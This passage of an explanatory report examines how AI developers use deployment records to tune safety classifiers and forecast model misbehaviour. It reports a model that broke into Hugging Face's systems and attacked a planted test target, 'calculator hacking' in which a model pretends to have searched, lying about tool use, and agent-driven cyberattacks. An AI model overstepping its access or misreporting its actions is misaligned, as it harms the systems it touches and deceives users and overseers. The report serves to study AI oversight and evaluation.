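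Anthropic reported that the new safeguards produced 60% fewer false positives, and told users of Claude Code, its coding agent, to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. It attributed the drop in false positives partly to the decision to allow searches for flaws, but did not say how much of the drop was due to that decision.

How much the classifier improved depends heavily on how many of the original interventions were source-code searches, which are now allowed. Suppose the old safeguards intervened 100 times and the new ones intervene 40 times on the same work. If 40 of the original interventions were source-code searches, the new permission accounts for 40 of the 60 that disappeared. The classifier removed the other 20, which is a third of the 60 original interventions that weren't source-code searches. If 10 were source-code searches, the classifier removed 50 of the remaining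 90, or 56%.

The best evidence that the classifier itself improved is that Fable 5.1 blocks tasks such as secure coding, patching known flaws and responding to incidents less often than Fable 5 did. Anthropic had always meant to allow these tasks, so new permissions can't explain the change. Anthropic also chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1, which on its own would have increased blocking.

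Anthropic checked that the new safeguards still caught harmful requests by running them on examples of prohibited and high-risk work. The safeguards flagged essentially all of the examples. They also caught the searches of compiled programs, some of which Claude Sonnet 5's safeguards missed. These results rule out a large drop in the share of recognisable harmful requests that the safeguards catch. They are weaker evidence about disguised requests than the tests with an automated attacker, in which Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5.

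The two headline percentages are hard to compare. Anthropic counted harmless requests inside the safety margin as false positives in its biology results but not in its cyber results. The baseline for the cyber figure is also unclear. The system card compares Fable 5.1 with Fable 5 at launch, while the announcement compares it with Fable 5's "previous safeguards", which might include the stricter classifier that Anthropic added after Amazon's report. If they do, part of the improvement only reversed the July increase in false positives.

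### Turning records into tests

A developer can also save conversations that a model handled badly and test the next model on them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes Production Benchmarks, which OpenAI built from difficult real conversations after its earlier tests became too easy. Another test uses ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported factual errors, and checks whether the new model makes any error and whether it repeats the reported one.

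Tests built from an earlier model's failures are good for checking whether OpenAI has fixed known problems, but they can exaggerate progress. Suppose two models each fail on 1% of conversations, and their failures are unrelated. If the test consists only of the first model's failures, the first model scores zero and the second scores about 99%, although neither is safer. OpenAI warns that error rates on these tests do not represent average traffic.

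Developers can also search for failures that nobody has reported. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI used reasoning models to find conversations in which the user's mood got worse and judge whether ChatGPT had caused it. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for model behavior. In one, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete selected data, but the macro deleted entire rows, and the mistake became clear only when the user complained.

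A single serious incident can also lead to a new test. After one of its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI took some of the hardest problems in ExploitGym and planted a second, easier target in the surrounding test software. A well-behaved model should leave that target alone, even if it keeps failing at the assigned problem. At maximum reasoning effort and without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. OpenAI says it did not build training exercises to target this test, but cautions that the result is limited evidence about behavior in other situations.

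### Predicting how the next model will behave

Collections of difficult conversations don't show how often a new model will misbehave in ordinary use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe OpenAI's attempt to estimate this:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations, with identifying details removed, and cut each one off after a user's message.
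2. Have the unreleased model write the next response.
3. Search the responses for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Count how often each known kind occurs, and use that rate as the forecast.
5. After release, measure real traffic in the same way and compare.

Researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including sexual content and lying about the use of tools, and finalised their forecasts before looking at the real rates. However, they had updated their method after the model's release.

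In 84% of cases where a misbehaviour's real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall. In the categories that OpenAI's collection of difficult prompts also covered, the simulation was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts.

The simulation was less successful at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, it was no more accurate overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. It did better than that assumption in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5. But developers don't know in advance which categories will change that much, so they can't use the simulation only where it works best.

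The largest error involved "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and behaves as if it had done a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the product. They estimate that their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 if they had reproduced the product perfectly.

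Still, the simulation would have revealed this misbehaviour before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to show it. Models are also less likely to recognise simulated conversations as tests. When researchers asked a model to identify evaluations, it flagged at least 98.9% of conversations from traditional tests, but only about 5% of real conversations. It flagged simulated conversations at close to the same rate as real ones.

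Agents are harder to simulate because their next action depends on files and services that may have changed, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore had another model imitate the tools' responses. It gave that model the original conversation, a copy of the code from the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. When a separate model was asked to pick the real session over a simulated one, it picked the simulated one 49.5% of the time, almost the same as guessing. Without the extra information, it picked the simulated one only 11.6% of the time.

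Before releasing Astra, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. Astra received about 53% fewer flags than Sol for more serious misbehaviour. OpenAI treats this mainly as evidence about risk inside the company, because outside customers use the model differently.

Outside researchers can't see private traffic, but they can try the same method on public conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, used about 100,000 WildChat conversations, which users agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. They generated new responses with five OpenAI models and compared the results with real traffic. For ordinary chats, the predictions were typically within a factor of about three. For the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely linked to agents, the errors were about 37 times as large, probably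 because WildChat consists mostly of short conversations without tools.

They also ran 10,000 of the conversations on 15 models from four companies. Eleven of those models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating artificial test conversations, and the two methods ranked them in almost the same order. This is surprising because Petri tests for high-stakes misbehaviour, while WildChat contains mostly everyday questions. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that ordinary chats may reveal a general tendency towards unsafe behaviour, or that common, minor failures may largely determine Petri's scores. If the second explanation is right, neither ranking provides much evidence about rare and serious failures.

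### What the records leave out

Deployment records make overblocking much more visible than successful misuse. If safeguards wrongly block 10,000 requests and 2% of those blocks lead to complaints, the developer receives 200 complaints, but it probably receives none when ten attackers get what they want. Searching for unhappy users can also miss successful misuse. In one of Sheahan's cases, ChatGPT wrote a message asking someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The search found this case, which Sheahan calls "a fortunate catch", only because the user also seemed distressed, so it would have missed a calm scammer.

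Blocks also change what people ask. Some users reword their requests, and others stop using the model for that kind of work. If half the biologists stopped using Fable, its biology fallbacks might fall by almost half without any improvement in the classifier. Running the old and new classifiers on the same saved requests avoids this error. But saved requests don't include those that people never made, and the records from Fable 5's first two months probably contain few serious biology projects because the model blocked almost all of them.

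Rare disasters may not appear in the records. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10% chance of including it. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling suspicious conversations more heavily, then correcting for the oversampling when estimating the overall rate. OpenAI's *Alignment Research Blog* describes LASER, a tool that combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to choose the conversations most useful to evaluate.

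Reviewing more conversations is unlikely to find harmful ones that the selection method misses. Suppose 10 of 10 million conversations are harmful, and a filter flags 100,000 conversations, including nine of the harmful ones. Reviewing every flagged conversation would find those nine. Reviewing another 100,000 chosen at random from the remaining 9.9 million would have only about a 1% chance of finding the tenth, which might be the most skilfully disguised.

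Old traffic also becomes less useful when a new model can do something its predecessor couldn't. OpenAI's study found that changes in users' requests caused fairly small errors, but its four models were similar and came out within months of each other. A model that can write working exploits may attract attackers who had no use for the previous one, and their requests would be missing from the old records.

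Privacy rules further limit the evidence. OpenAI's main study used only conversations from people who let the company use their data to improve its models. It left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and traffic from developers' own software. The study therefore probably missed many professional scientists and security teams, as well as attackers who automate their requests. Similarly, Anthropic can't search for wrongful blocks in the traffic of customers whose data it doesn't keep.

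The two Fable revisions can be right despite these gaps, because a developer can be fairly confident that a question about a blood test is harmless without knowing how many attackers it has missed. The gaps matter more when a developer loosens restrictions on dual-use work, because finding no visible harm in the records is weak evidence that the work is safe to allow.

### Whether evidence from use has tightened a threshold

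Developers have changed classifiers and other controls in response to evidence from use, sometimes making them stricter. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused internal work that did not meet its new safeguards and required Astra to pass alignment tests before employees could use it. But OpenAI was responding to a model's behaviour inside the company, not to how customers had used a released model.

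There is no clear published case of a developer making a capability threshold stricter because of evidence from deployment. When Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk in August, it changed a risk rating but not its capability thresholds. The framework revision that OpenAI promised after the Hugging Face incident could be the first, depending on what it changes.

Thresholds usually describe what a model can do without safeguards, while deployment records show what people did with safeguards on. If nobody has used Fable to make a weapon, the model may lack the ability, the safeguards may have worked, or nobody may have tried. Testing the model with safeguards off is a better way to distinguish these explanations.

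Evidence of successful misuse is more informative, because it shows that a model can help cause harm under real conditions. Anthropic's compliance framework has two tiers for cyberattacks. Models in the lower tier still depend on people to complete large operations, while those in the higher tier can run whole operations themselves, develop new attack methods and adapt as they go. In September, Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in the lower tier based on its test results, but said the model was getting closer to the higher one.

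That same month, Anthropic described real attacks in which agents running on less capable models had done nearly all the work. These cases are direct evidence of how much human help an attack needs, which is part of what separates the tiers. They don't prove that any model has reached the higher tier, because that also requires new attack methods. Anthropic could say in advance what kind of real attack would make it reassess a model's tier, so that serious misuse could lead to a new threshold decision as well as a better classifier.
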